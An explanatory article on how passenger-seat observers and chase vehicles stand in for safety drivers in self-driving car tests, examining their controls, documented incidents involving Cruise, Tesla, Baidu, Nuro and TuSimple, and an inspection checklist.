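# Chase vehicles and passenger-seat observers as interim substitutes for safety drivers

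## Safety drivers and the two arrangements that stand in for them

A safety driver is a trained person who sits in the driver's seat of a self-driving test vehicle, with the steering wheel and pedals within reach, and takes over when something goes wrong. Developers usually begin testing on public roads with a safety driver in every car and aim to end with only passengers aboard. As an intermediate stage, some developers move the employee to the front passenger seat or to a second car that follows the self-driving one.

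A passenger-seat observer is a company employee who watches the drive from the front passenger seat and can usually stop the car but not steer it. Companies prefer titles such as "safety monitor", "safety operator" or "safety engineer". A chase vehicle is a staffed car that follows a self-driving car to watch it and, in some set-ups, to stop or recover it. Companies tend to present these arrangements as temporary. When Cruise, a developer backed by General Motors, put an operator in the passenger seat in 2020, it promised in a statement printed by CBT News that it would eventually remove the operator.

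### The automated driving system and where it stops

All these people watch the automated driving system, the hardware and software that steers, brakes and accelerates the car without a human driver. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motors Vehicles' testing rules, defines the system more strictly than everyday usage does. The system must be able to perform the whole "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis, or have been designed to do so. The task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what is on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

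California bases its limits on SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems. A robotaxi that works within a mapped part of a city is typically Level 4. A Level 4 system must handle its own failures without relying on a human, and prototypes have safety drivers because nobody has yet shown that their systems can do this.

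Dealing with a failure generally means stopping the car. A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that the car reaches to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot continue. Under SAE International's standard, the car may leave the traffic lanes first or may halt in its current path, depending on what has failed and where. A car stopped in a live lane is a hazard, but moving it out of the lane can also do harm. *GM's Cruise has removed humans from the driver's seat* (Mathews, 2024) recounts that in October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran over a woman whom another vehicle had just hit, then dragged her about 20 feet while attempting to pull over. How the car stops matters a good deal because stopping is most of what the two substitute arrangements offer.

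### The four jobs of a safety driver

An industry guideline, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), gives the safety driver two duties, to anticipate a failure and to control the vehicle during one. In practice, these duties involve four jobs: watching the road, noticing an error, steering or braking, and driving on afterwards.

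In a hypothetical case, a self-driving car pulls out to pass a delivery van parked at the right-hand kerb without detecting an oncoming cyclist. Because safety drivers watch the whole road as if there were no automation, the driver has already seen the cyclist, which is the easy part of the job.

Noticing the error is harder, because the sign of trouble is that the vehicle has not started braking. Only someone who knows when this system normally starts to slow down can tell that it is late. For that reason, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium wants companies to teach safety drivers how the system detects objects and plans its path, and where its sensors are weak. The consortium also concedes in its guideline that the work gets harder as the technology improves, because failures become rarer and the driver must stay alert for longer between them.

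The safety driver then brakes or steers back behind the van. California's rules require a test driver who can take over "at any time" and respond immediately. The industry guideline defines the role by the controls the person can use: brake, accelerator, steering and gear selector. The accelerator matters because a car that has stalled across a junction or a railway crossing may need to move.

The safety driver's last job, which attracts little attention, is to keep driving after the emergency. Once the cyclist has passed, the driver steers around the van manually and continues down the street, so the car does not become an obstacle in the road. In a short note to its definition, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium states that a test driver who has taken over the whole task is simply a conventional driver.

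### What the passenger seat and the chase vehicle keep

| Job | Passenger-seat observer | Chase vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the road | Keeps it, from the other side of the car | Keeps part of it, from behind |
| Notice an error | Keeps it | Does it late, once the car's movement shows the error |
| Steer or brake | Loses steering; usually keeps a way to stop the car | Loses steering in most set-ups; stops the car late, or not at all |
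| Drive on afterwards | Does it late, after changing seats | Does it late, after reaching the car on foot |

Test vehicles carried a second person in the passenger seat before anyone used that person as a substitute for the safety driver. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends at least two people aboard for early-stage tests. The second, a co-driver, takes notes, talks to the control centre and points out hazards, so that the safety driver can concentrate on safety. If a co-driver points out a cyclist, the safety driver can act on the warning, but a passenger-seat observer has no one at the wheel to warn.

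In the case of the van, the observer sees almost what a safety driver would see, except that where traffic keeps to the right, the van hides the oncoming lane for longer from the right-hand seat than from the left. The observer feels the car's motion and can sense that braking is late, but can only stop the car, either with a stop command, which the automated driving system carries out, or with an emergency stop, which applies the brakes directly. Either way, the car comes to rest on the wrong side of the road, in front of the cyclist. That may well be enough at low speed, but the observer cannot steer back behind the van, which might have been better.

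Observers' ability to intervene differs by company, and the public often does not know what they can do. Cruise said in a 2020 statement that its operator could stop the car in an emergency but did not have standard driver controls. When Cruise moved some of its Houston safety drivers to the passenger seat in 2024, a spokesperson told Mathews that they still had controls to stop the vehicle at any time. Fortune (2025) reported that it was unclear what influence the employees in the passenger seats had when Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin.

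A chase crew is in a worse position. In the van example, the self-driving car and the van are between the crew and the cyclist. Unless the car sends back its camera feed, the crew learns of the error from the car's movement, when the car is already in the oncoming lane. A crew that can order a stop has to do it over a radio link, which adds to the latency, the delay between a person's action and the car's response. Some chase vehicles may have no such link. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* (Hurd, 2026) describes staff following Tesla's cars but does not describe any way for them to intervene.

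After the car stops, a chase crew can park behind it to shield it, and one of the crew can walk up and drive it away. An observer can drive it away by changing seats. Both need a car with manual controls. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* that Tesla's Cybercab, which began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026, has no steering wheel or pedals. Unless the maker adds temporary controls, such a car cannot have a safety driver, so a developer who wants an employee close by can use only an observer or a chase vehicle.

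### Remote operators and passengers with a stop button

A remote operator is a person at a distance who advises the car or drives it over a data link. The California Code of Regulations formerly defined this as a single role, covering anyone outside the driver's seat who engaged and monitored the car. The current rules date from 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and they split the role in two. A remote assistant gives the system information, new goals or an alert that it should fall back to a minimal risk condition. A remote driver brakes, steers or accelerates in real time.

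How a remote operator's work begins matters more than the operator's distance from the car. SAE International's standard describes remote assistance as event-driven, meaning it starts when the automated driving system meets a situation it cannot manage. In the van example, the system has not registered the cyclist, so it would not request help. An observer or a chase crew watches one car for the whole trip and can react to an error the system has missed. A remote operator could do the same only by watching a single car continuously over a video link. Companies can combine the roles. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that Cruise monitored its San Francisco cars remotely in 2020 and also placed an employee in the front seat.

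Formal definitions classify an observer by the controls they have rather than the seat they occupy. SAE International allows a remote driver to be inside the vehicle, so an observer who steered with a hand-held controller would count as a remote driver. California defines the driver's seat as any position inside the car from which a person can perform the dynamic driving task, so a passenger seat with a full second set of controls is a driver's seat. An observer who can only stop the car is not in a driver's seat and does not meet the state's definition of a test driver.

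An ordinary passenger may also have a stop button, but only an observer has a duty to monitor the car. Under California's definition, a passenger can summon the car and enter a destination but has no role in its operation and does not monitor it. Passengers may sleep or read, and most have never learned how the system behaves when it is about to fail. A company can therefore base a safety argument on an observer who is watching and has a working control, but not on the chance that a passenger will press the button in time.

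The word "driverless" does not capture these distinctions. Under SAE International's standard, a car is in driverless operation if it is empty or if nobody aboard is a driver or a user on standby to take over the driving. A car can therefore qualify even if it carries an observer who can only request a stop or has a chase vehicle behind it. The term is useful only with a note of who is aboard or following.

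### A short timeline

- January 2019: Yandex, a Russian internet company, reported more than 2,000 passenger rides in Russia with only a safety engineer in the front passenger seat.
- December 2020: Cruise began tests in San Francisco with nobody behind the wheel and an operator in the passenger seat holding a "kill switch", according to Axios' *Cruise unleashes driverless test cars in San Francisco* (2020).
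- April 2022: Beijing allowed Baidu and Pony.ai to carry the public with nobody behind the wheel, on condition that a safety supervisor sat in the front passenger seat, according to TTNews' *China Grants First Driverless Taxi Permits to Baidu, Pony.ai*.
- June 2025: Tesla opened its Austin service to invited riders with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car, according to TTNews' *Tesla's Modest Robotaxi Rollout Staged for Retail Investors*.
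- January 2026: Tesla began Austin rides with no employee in the car, while a rider's video, which Hurd cited, showed chase vehicles following.

The date of Yandex's change is uncertain. Its service in the town of Innopolis opened in late August 2018, and Yandex described the whole operation as running with an engineer in the passenger seat. But Guidehouse Insights, whose analyst rode in the car in Las Vegas, wrote that the service "eventually" went driverless, which suggests it opened with someone at the wheel.

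Most of these steps were small. Cruise's permit covered five cars, and its video of the first trip showed a residential street at night with no other moving cars. Baidu started with ten cars. In January 2026 Tesla removed the observer from only "a few" of its Austin cars, according to its head of AI, quoted in TTNews' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026). By August the fleet there appeared to operate fully autonomously, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026).

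### Safety or appearance

People who approve, run or report on these arrangements need to know what difference each one makes in an emergency, compared with having a safety driver and with having nobody. That depends on what controls the person in the chase vehicle or passenger seat has, what they can see and how many seconds they have to act, and much of it can be calculated. They also need to know whether the arrangement is there for safety or for appearance.

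The suspicion about appearance has some basis. An empty driver's seat looks impressive, and companies have described it in generous terms. General Motors told investors in October 2024 that Cruise had resumed "limited driverless testing" in Houston, but Mathews found that the safety drivers had moved to the passenger seat. Elon Musk's announcement that Tesla's cars had no safety monitor inside was literally true, and the company's shares rose as much as 4% that day, according to TTNews.

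Publicity does not explain every case. In Beijing, the permit required the supervisor. While Tesla used observers in Austin, it kept safety drivers behind the wheel in the San Francisco Bay Area, as InsideEVs noted, and as of January 2026 it had not applied for the California permit needed to test without them. Where the employee sits seems to depend on local law as well as the state of the technology. A company's motive also does not determine whether the employee can stop the car in time, since a firm seeking publicity may install a stop control that works and a cautious firm may rely in good faith on one that acts too late.

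## What the person in the passenger seat can control

Companies rarely disclose whether an observer's button sends the driving software a stop command or triggers an emergency stop that acts directly on the brakes. With a stop command, the software still controls how hard the vehicle brakes and where it stops.

A stop command lets working software brake gently enough for the car behind to react, or clear a junction before halting. But the observer is relying on the same system that has just made a mistake. This matters less when the command is to stop in lane, because that takes little more than braking, and a system that has failed to detect a cyclist can still carry it out. Pulling over is riskier because the system has to find a gap and steer into it, and may steer into the cyclist it failed to detect. If the software has frozen, the car may not respond to either command.

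An emergency stop button still works when the software freezes, provided its signal does not pass through the frozen computer. It is also cruder, because it can brake as hard on a wet bend as on a dry straight and will stop the car on a railway crossing if the observer presses it there.

Some designs fall in between, such as a button that triggers a small separate controller to apply the brakes while the main computer keeps steering. An engineer would ask which computers, cables and power supplies the stop control shares with the driving software, because the failure of a shared part can disable both.

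You can't tell from a button's label how much control it gives the passenger. MOIA, Volkswagen's ride-sharing company, has a red "SOS/Stop" button above the seats of its test vehicles that first connects the rider to the control centre. GM planned a button for passengers who wanted to end a ride because of an emergency, but ending the ride could mean anything from braking hard to dropping the passenger off at the next corner.

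Here is what companies, regulators and reporters have made public about three set-ups:

| Set-up | Control within reach | Effect | Does it bypass the automated driving system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2020 | Switch near the gear selector | Stops the car | Undisclosed |
| Tesla, Austin, 2025 | "Stop in Lane" on the centre screen | Halts the car where it is | Undisclosed, probably not |
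| Tesla, Austin, 2025 | "Pull Over" on the screen | Sends the car to the roadside | No |
| Tesla, Austin, 2025 | Door-release button | Disputed | Unknown |
| Baidu and Pony.ai, Beijing, 2022 | Unnamed; the city's test rules call for a remote-control device | Gives control to a person | Yes, if the cars carried such a device |

### Cruise's switch

All of Cruise's cars had an emergency switch in the centre channel near the gear shift, according to *Cruise is now testing fully driverless cars in San Francisco* (Hawkins, 2020). A person in either front seat could reach the switch. Reports by Motor Authority and AARP are consistent with Cruise's statement that the operator had no standard driver controls.

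None of these reports explains how the switch worked. Axios called it a "kill switch", which suggests that it cut something off, but it could have applied the brakes, cut power to the motor or signalled the software to stop. Cruise fitted the switch to all its cars, including those with a safety driver, who already had a brake pedal and would have had little use for a button that only signalled the software. This is weak evidence that it was a hardware switch that disconnected the automation. Disconnecting the automation is enough when a safety driver can take over, but with nobody at the wheel the switch must also apply the brakes, or the car will keep rolling.

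It is also unclear whether anyone else could have steered. Hawkins reported that Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, declined to say whether the company's remote staff could take control. The permit limited the risk by capping the cars at 30 mph and keeping them off the road in heavy fog and heavy rain. A control that can only stop the car is easier to justify at low speeds, where stopping distances are short. Cruise's 2024 statement to Mathews about its Houston cars was no more specific about the controls.

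### Tesla's screen buttons

Tesla's Austin cars were Model Ys with their steering wheels and pedals in place. Riders had "Pull Over" and "Support" buttons on the rear touchscreen, and the observer had one additional control, "Stop in Lane", on the main screen, according to Not a Tesla App.

"Pull Over" is clearly a stop command, since the system has to choose where to stop and steer there. The car does not always stop at the kerb. EVWire (2025) listed a ride from the first four days in which a rider pressed the button while the car was waiting behind traffic, and the car stopped partly inside an intersection.

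"Stop in Lane" is probably a stop command too, although Tesla has not explained it. TechEBlog's *Tesla Model Y Robotaxi User Interface Spy Shots* showed a developer screen, leaked before the launch, with a large button marked "Emergency Stop" beside "Pull Over". Tesla may have changed the name because the button's function changed, or only to sound less alarming. Tesla tends to use the language of requests, and its service page, *Robotaxi*, promises riders that they can always "request the ride to pull over or stop".

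Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has a physical STOP button between the dome lights. Pressing it makes the same request as touching "Pull Over", according to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026). The car then stops at the side of the road as soon as it safely can, which may take longer on a highway.

A touchscreen is an awkward place for an emergency control because the observer cannot feel for the button and has to look away from the road to find it. The touchscreen also does not respond if the car loses its low-voltage power supply, according to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), the company's instructions for police and fire crews.

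### The door-button dispute

Videos of the first Austin rides led people to suspect that the observer had another control. Many showed the observer gripping a handle on the right side of the passenger seat, "possibly with emergency controls", according to Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* (2025), which added that nobody had confirmed this. Other people noticed observers holding a hand over the button that electronically opens the passenger door in an ordinary Model Y, and critics concluded that Tesla had turned it into a kill switch.

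Elon Musk's only recorded answer neither confirms nor denies the theory. Aregay's *Elon Musk Responds to The Suggestion Tesla Has Added a Special* recounts that a Tesla supporter posted a spoof video in which he presses the button in his own car and the video cuts to an explosion. Musk replied twice, each time with a laughing emoji, and did not explain why the observers kept their hands there.

Some owners then pressed the button while their own cars were driving themselves, and nothing happened. The test shows that the consumer software does not respond to the button, but it does not show what the robotaxi software did. Aregay took the result as a sign that the button was available for another use.

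Tesla's documents offer some support for the theory that pressing the door button could stop the car. In its August 2025 plan for emergency crews, Tesla stated that a robotaxi is designed to leave autonomous mode and park when a cabin door opens or a passenger unbuckles, and that a button near the door panel opens the door from inside. But Tesla wrote this advice for crews immobilising a car that has already stopped, and it does not cover pressing the button at 30 mph. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) adds that the door must also remain open.

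The Cybercab has a door lever that can stop the moving car. According to Tesla, pulling the lever all the way up ends the trip and makes the car stop in its lane as soon as it safely can, while a light pull has no effect. At highway speed the car may pull over instead. The software chooses between the two, so even this lever only sends it a command to stop. The Cybercab is also a different car from those used in the Austin launch, and Tesla described the lever more than a year after that launch.

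In the best-known emergency of the first week, which involved a delivery truck, the observer used the touchscreen. This is some evidence against the theory that the door button works as an emergency stop, because the observer would probably have pressed the button if it were the quickest way to stop. The observer may, however, have been saving it for something worse. The theory is plausible but unproven, so a regulator should not count the button as a safety control until someone has tested it in a moving robotaxi on a closed track.

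### What "manual control" meant in Beijing

Reports on Beijing's April 2022 permits seem to differ on the role of the person in the front passenger seat. Roth, in *Baidu and Pony.ai become first robotaxi services to operate without safety drivers*, called this person a supervisor. Electronics360's *Pony.ai, Baidu to test driverless robotaxis in Beijing, China* (2022) referred to a driver in the passenger seat. China Daily described a backup driver who was there to "take manual control in case of an emergency", but did not specify the equipment for doing so.

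The city's general rules for road tests suggest how all three could be right. Under the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *北京市自动驾驶车辆道路测试管理实施细则（试行）*, a "test driver" in a driverless test may sit in the driver's seat, in another seat or at a remote station. The developer must install remote-control equipment that lets the test driver, inside or outside the car, immediately switch the car to manual mode and control it. Test drivers need at least 50 hours of practice with this equipment, which suggests that the city expected them to do more than press a stop button.

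In these rules, "manual" means that a person is commanding the car, whether or not they are at the wheel. The same person is a "supervisor" on an uneventful trip and could take "manual control" in an emergency. If the equipment allowed steering, the person counted as a remote driver.

Some doubt remains about which controls the cars had for the observer. Baidu and Pony.ai had been testing in a special policy zone that opened to driverless tests in October 2021, according to China Electronics News (2022), and the zone may have set its own terms. Baidu told the newspaper that its safety system had three layers: the car's own intelligence, redundant monitoring and "parallel driving", its name for remote driving. That list does not include a switch or controller for the front passenger. Perhaps the observer could only stop the car, and a remote operator would have done any driving.

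Under the next permits, the safety operator moved to the back seat, China Daily reported that November. Someone sitting there can't easily reach a switch by the gear selector, so any control the operator had must have been portable or within reach of the rear seats.

### A second brake pedal

Driving-school cars commonly have a second brake pedal in front of the instructor, linked by a rod or cable to the learner's pedal. None of these companies has confirmed fitting one for an observer. The only report suggesting one came from Notebookcheck, which wrote just before the Austin launch that Tesla's employee would "allegedly" have a brake pedal as well as emergency stop buttons. Engadget and Not a Tesla App described the cars' controls after the launch without mentioning a pedal.

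A pedal would give the observer an emergency stop that does not depend on the driving software. The observer could keep a foot over it and would not have to look down to find it. A pedal would also allow the observer to slow the car slightly on a suspicion, as a safety driver does, and let it continue if the suspicion proved wrong. With a stop button, the observer can only do nothing or halt the car in traffic, so a sensible person waits until the danger is certain.

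If developers gave the observer a brake pedal like a driving instructor's, the automated driving system would have to keep steering while the observer braked, because the driver's seat would be empty. In a driving-school car, the learner keeps steering when the instructor brakes. In many cars with driver assistance, pressing the brake switches the assistance off, which is safe only because a driver is holding the wheel. The pedal also would not let the observer steer around obstacles, and an anxious observer who braked too often would raise the risk of being hit from behind.

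### The stop behind the UPS truck

The case that supporters and critics cite most appears in a video that circulated on 24 June 2025, the third day of Tesla's Austin service. Dave Lee, a Tesla investor and YouTuber, was arriving at his drop-off point behind a UPS truck when the truck stopped and began reversing into a space at the kerb. The Tesla was heading for the same space, with its steering wheel turning sharply to the right, according to Teslarati's *Watch the first true Tesla Robotaxi intervention by safety monitor* (2025), and did not seem to react to the truck. The observer pressed "Stop in Lane" on the centre touchscreen and the car halted. Lee ended the ride there. The truck was now blocking the robotaxi, which backed out by itself, as EVWire noted.

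Accounts differ on who was at fault. Futurism (2025) described a near-collision in which the car failed to recognise that a truck was reversing. Teslarati suggested that the truck might have cut the Tesla off, and pointed out that the space looked too small for the truck. Both may be right, since a self-driving car has to cope with drivers who reverse into unsuitable spaces. The video doesn't show whether the car would have braked by itself a moment later, which only Tesla's logs could settle.

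The observer did well, and the control was adequate for a slow manoeuvre at the kerb, but stopping left the Tesla in the truck's path. If the UPS driver had kept reversing, a safety driver could have sounded the horn and backed away. Without one, avoiding a collision would have depended on the UPS driver looking in the mirrors.

A stop was also the right response about three weeks later, when a robotaxi carrying a rider named Joe Tegtmeyer tried to drive over a railway crossing as a locomotive approached. Fortune (2025) reported that the observer stopped the car until the train had passed. If the observer had noticed the train only once the car was on the tracks, pressing the same button would have kept the car there, and the observer would have needed an accelerator instead.

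### The seat change in traffic

In August 2025 the investment firm Ark Invest, a Tesla shareholder, filmed a ride in which a Tesla robotaxi could not complete a left turn and got stuck in traffic. A stop button was of no use because the car had already stopped. The observer got out among the other vehicles, moved to the driver's seat and drove the rest of the trip manually. This account comes from Electrek's *Awkward Tesla Robotaxi incident proves they are putting optics over safety*, which is critical of the arrangement. Ark had edited the video, so it does not show how long the change took or how the observer got around the car.

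In June, a rider known as Dirty Tesla reported an earlier change of this kind. He said that after dropping him off, his robotaxi had trouble leaving a tight car park and seemed to back into a parked car. It stopped abruptly and flashed its hazard lights. The rider said the observer climbed into the driver's seat and drove away once the other car had left, although Futurism noted that the footage does not show this part.

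Tesla's plan for emergency crews gives some idea of how an observer would move to the driver's seat. The car should park when the observer unbuckles and opens the door, so it is unlikely to drive off while the observer walks around it. But it then stays in the traffic lane, with the rider inside, until someone is at the wheel. The new driver has to press the brake pedal to wake the car, select a gear and accelerate. Police officers and firefighters must first show identification to a camera so that a Tesla employee can unlock the controls. A similar approval step for observers could make a half-minute seat change take much longer, but Tesla has not published whether they need one.

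Staff may not always have to get out. Tesla tells emergency crews that its representatives can move a robotaxi remotely if it has stopped in a dangerous position. It is unclear why nobody did so in these two cases. EVMagz reported that on some later trips Tesla put the observer in the driver's seat from the start, so the observer would not have had to get out.

### Checklist for inspecting a passenger-seat set-up

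An inspector who has the car, a closed track and access to the logs can answer most of the questions that the companies have not.

1. Ask for a list of every control the observer can reach, and have someone press each one at the highest speed the permit allows. Include any door button that observers keep a hand on.
2. Trace the signal from each control to the brakes, noting every computer, cable and power supply that it shares with the automated driving system.
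3. Repeat the test with the driving software frozen, and again while it is commanding the car to accelerate. If the control stops the car both times, treat it as an emergency stop. Otherwise treat it as a stop command.
4. Press the control on a bend and check that the car keeps steering while it brakes.
5. Give the order to pull over where there is no room at the kerb, and again just before a junction and a mock railway crossing. Record where the car comes to rest.
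6. Sit in the observer's seat with the belt on and try to find the control while watching the road. If it is on a touchscreen, check whether a menu or a call can cover it, and ask what the observer should use when the screen goes dark.
7. Find out who can cancel the observer's stop. Tesla advises emergency crews to keep a door open so that the car does not re-engage, so ask whether a rider, a remote operator or the system itself could set the car moving again.
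8. Time a complete seat change, from standstill to the first movement under manual control, including any call for permission. If the car has no steering wheel, ask how staff will move it.
9. Obtain the logs of past stops. Beijing's rules require a record of which seat each command came from, and in Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* the company lists an "emergency stop event" alongside collisions among the events that unlock vehicle data. The log should give the time of the press, of the first braking and of the standstill, because without those three times nobody can calculate whether the observer's stop comes soon enough.

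## What a chase vehicle can do

The crew of a chase vehicle cannot reach the controls of the car in front. In an emergency they can control it only by radio, and to help afterwards they have to get out and walk to it. They might help in five ways: watching and recording the drive, sending a stop command, shielding the car from traffic behind, reaching the scene quickly, and supplying a driver to move a stuck car. Each job needs its own equipment, so a chase vehicle may be able to do all five or only the first.

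### Watching and recording

A crew needs only a car to follow and watch a self-driving car, and a camera to record it. From behind, they can notice things that the self-driving car's own sensors may miss, such as a dead brake light, a slight weave in the lane or other drivers swerving around it. Their footage also provides independent evidence after a near miss. If the automated driving system never detected a cyclist, the cyclist will not appear in its list of detected objects, and engineers will have to search the raw video. If a crew member wrote down the time, the engineers can go straight to that part of the video.

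This work makes later trips safer, once engineers have fixed what the crew saw. It does nothing for the cyclist on the day.

The best-documented chase crews followed a delivery robot. In December 2018 Nuro, a Californian company, began delivering groceries in Scottsdale, Arizona, with the R1, an electric vehicle with a top speed of 25 mph. The R1 had no room for a person, so Nuro used a second vehicle instead of a safety driver. Phoenix New Times' *Nuro Tells Police How to Stop Unmanned Vehicles in Arizona* describes the company's guide for police, in which Nuro promised that a "safety chase" vehicle, "specially equipped to monitor, evaluate, and serve as a backup control platform", would usually follow an R1. The crew also had to watch for police officers trying to pull the robot over.

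### Stopping the car by radio

To stop the car, a crew needs a button, a transmitter, and a receiver in the car that connects either to the automated driving system or directly to the brakes. That connection determines whether the crew has a stop command or an emergency stop, as it does for the passenger-seat observer's button.

Nuro's chase crews could at least make the robot pull over. The company told police that the most efficient way to stop an R1 was to pull over the chase vehicle, whose operators would then bring the robot to the roadside "in convoy". It is reasonable to guess that the crews could also drive the robot, because Nuro had written in a safety report that its remote operators could perform a "full wireless command override". However, Phoenix New Times does not list the controls in the chase vehicle.

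TuSimple, a developer of self-driving trucks, gave its chase crew more limited control. In 2021 it sent a heavy truck about 80 miles through Arizona with nobody aboard. According to Overdrive's *Automated truck makes 80-mile run in Arizona*, an oversight vehicle behind the truck could put it in a minimal risk condition, which sounds like a stop command rather than an emergency stop.

Being close to the car does not guarantee a fast link. Electrek's *Tesla driverless robotaxi spotted in Austin for the first time* suggested in June 2025 that a trailing car could solve the latency problem of remote control. This could work if the two cars communicate directly by short-range radio. But if the crew's button is an app that uses the mobile network, the signal may pass through a mast and the company's servers before it reaches the car, much as it would from an office across town.

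The crew's more dependable advantage is that they can see the road directly. A remote operator has to wait for video from the car, and the operator's command then takes time to reach it. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), an investigation of seven US developers by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Motional, a robotaxi company, reported 300 milliseconds from car to operator and 80 from operator to car. A chase crew with a similar link who saw a danger through their own windscreen would have only the 80-millisecond delay. If the car blocked their view and they needed its camera feed, they would have to wait for the video too.

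Those figures are for remote-assistance centres, which mostly give advice in response to a car's request. A regulator would have to measure the delay in a chase vehicle's link separately, from the button press to the start of braking. Tesla gave the senator's office no delay figures.

### Shielding the car from traffic

If a self-driving car stops in a live lane, a chase vehicle can stop behind it to shield it from approaching traffic. The crew needs hazard lights, preferably a roof beacon or an illuminated arrow as well, and some training in where to park. If they stop close behind the car, a truck that hits them will push them into it. An ordinary car also lacks the crash cushion of the trucks that protect road workers, so the crew may be safer standing well off the road than sitting in the chase vehicle.

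A chase vehicle can also provide some protection while moving, by keeping tailgaters away from a car that may brake for no visible reason. But the chase driver must then leave a large enough gap to react to sudden braking.

The oversight vehicle and police both followed TuSimple's truck, with the police half a mile back, according to FreightWaves. At 65 mph, the police would have needed nearly 28 seconds to cover that distance, long enough for other vehicles to reach a stopped truck first. They could have closed a lane after a breakdown but probably could not have prevented an immediate collision. TuSimple chose to drive at night partly because there was less traffic, according to Tucson Weekly, and the lighter traffic may have protected the truck more than the escort did.

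### Reaching the scene and moving the car

Nuro's instructions to police suggest that a chase crew can spare officers from having to contact the company or wait for its staff to arrive. In Scottsdale, an officer who wanted the R1's documents could get them from a Nuro specialist in the chase vehicle. Without a chase vehicle, the officer had to contact Nuro and receive them electronically. In Texas, Nuro instructs officers dealing with a crashed or stalled car in driverless mode to call a hotline, after which a member of its operations team comes to the scene.

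Those minutes matter most when the car is blocking someone else. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, discusses such a case on his blog, Safe Autonomy (2023). In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco met a fire engine on its way to a fire at about 4 a.m. The robotaxi pulled over beside a stopped garbage truck, leaving too little room for the engine to pass, and the garbage truck's driver moved the truck out of the way. A chase crew could have driven the robotaxi away, but they would also have had to move their own car out of the fire engine's path.

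Moving a stuck car takes manual controls and enough people. In a crew of two, one person can drive the stuck car while the other keeps the chase vehicle in place as a shield. Someone working alone has to leave one of the two cars standing in the road.

The R1 had no steering wheel, so Nuro's chase vehicles carried tow hooks, and Nuro's specialists could operate the robot by remote control at an officer's direction. The company also agreed to complete a safety checklist, including spoken confirmation from the police, before returning a stopped R1 to autonomous mode. That is a sensible rule for any chase crew, since a person standing in front of a stopped robot needs to know that it will not start moving again.

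A crew member could get into one of Tesla's Model Y robotaxis and drive it, but could not do this with a Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla launched dozens of Cybercabs in Austin. Tesla told Senator Markey's office that its remote staff can take control of a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 mph. If that works on the Cybercab, remote staff could move one out of a junction without anyone getting in. Otherwise the crew would need a tow truck or temporary controls.

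### Documented functions and guesses

This is what the public record supports for the three operators known to have used chase vehicles:

| Function | Nuro R1, Scottsdale, 2018 | TuSimple truck, Arizona, 2021 | Tesla Model Y, Austin, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch and record | Watching documented | Watching documented | A rider's guess |
| Order a stop | Documented | Documented | Guess |
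| Shield from traffic | Guess | Guess | Guess |
| Reach the scene quickly | Documented | Guess | Guess |
| Move a stuck vehicle | Documented, with tow hooks | Guess | Guess |

Some of the guesses are safe. Any crew following closely can reach the scene, and most people would park behind a stranded car with their hazard lights on without being told to. The important guess is whether Tesla's crews could order a stop.

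There is no good evidence that Cruise used chase vehicles in San Francisco. Techyes (2020) mentions none among the company's safety measures, but a company's announcement may not list every precaution.

It is unclear whether companies testing in China used chase vehicles. Beijing's 2022 permits set a condition on where the safety operator sat in the car, which a company could have met with or without a chase vehicle. To check a particular programme, a reader could ask for its test plan and look for the terms 跟车 (a following car) and 伴随车 (an accompanying car).

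### Tesla's chase cars in Austin

Cars were following Tesla's robotaxis before the service opened. A video that Electrek described in June 2025 showed a Model Y with nobody at the wheel, followed by a second Tesla with a driver. Electrek thought the second car "likely" carried someone who could take control or activate a kill switch, but it based this only on the video. In September, Tesla moved its observers from the passenger seat to the driver's seat, according to a later Electrek report.

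On 22 January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Tesla had begun robotaxi rides in Austin "with no safety monitor in the car". That day Joe Tegtmeyer, a robotaxi rider, posted a video of one of the new rides, with a black Model Y following. Find Way's *Elon Musk claims Tesla robotaxis are now driving without safety monitors* (2026) quotes his comment on this "chase car": "I think they're using that for validation." Validation means checking that a system works as intended in real use.

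Accounts of the video differ slightly. Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’* described two robotaxis, each with a black Tesla close behind, while Landymore's *There’s Reportedly a Car Secretly Following Every Tesla Robotaxi* described one red robotaxi with two black Teslas behind it.

Electrek also wrote that the trailing cars "undoubtedly" had safety monitors inside, ready to intervene. Landymore and Hurd relied on Electrek's report and Tegtmeyer's video, so the three articles are not independent findings. The video is good evidence that cars followed, but it does not show what equipment the crews had. Tegtmeyer's guess is also unconfirmed, though it requires fewer assumptions, because a crew can help with validation just by watching.

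Tesla acknowledged the chase cars on its earnings call of 28 January, when it said it had stopped using them. According to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026), Musk told investors that the first rides without a monitor were paid rides, and that "as of maybe yesterday or so" Tesla no longer had a chase car. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, added that the service was continuing without any "rear car". If Musk was right about the date, chase cars followed the public rides for about five days.

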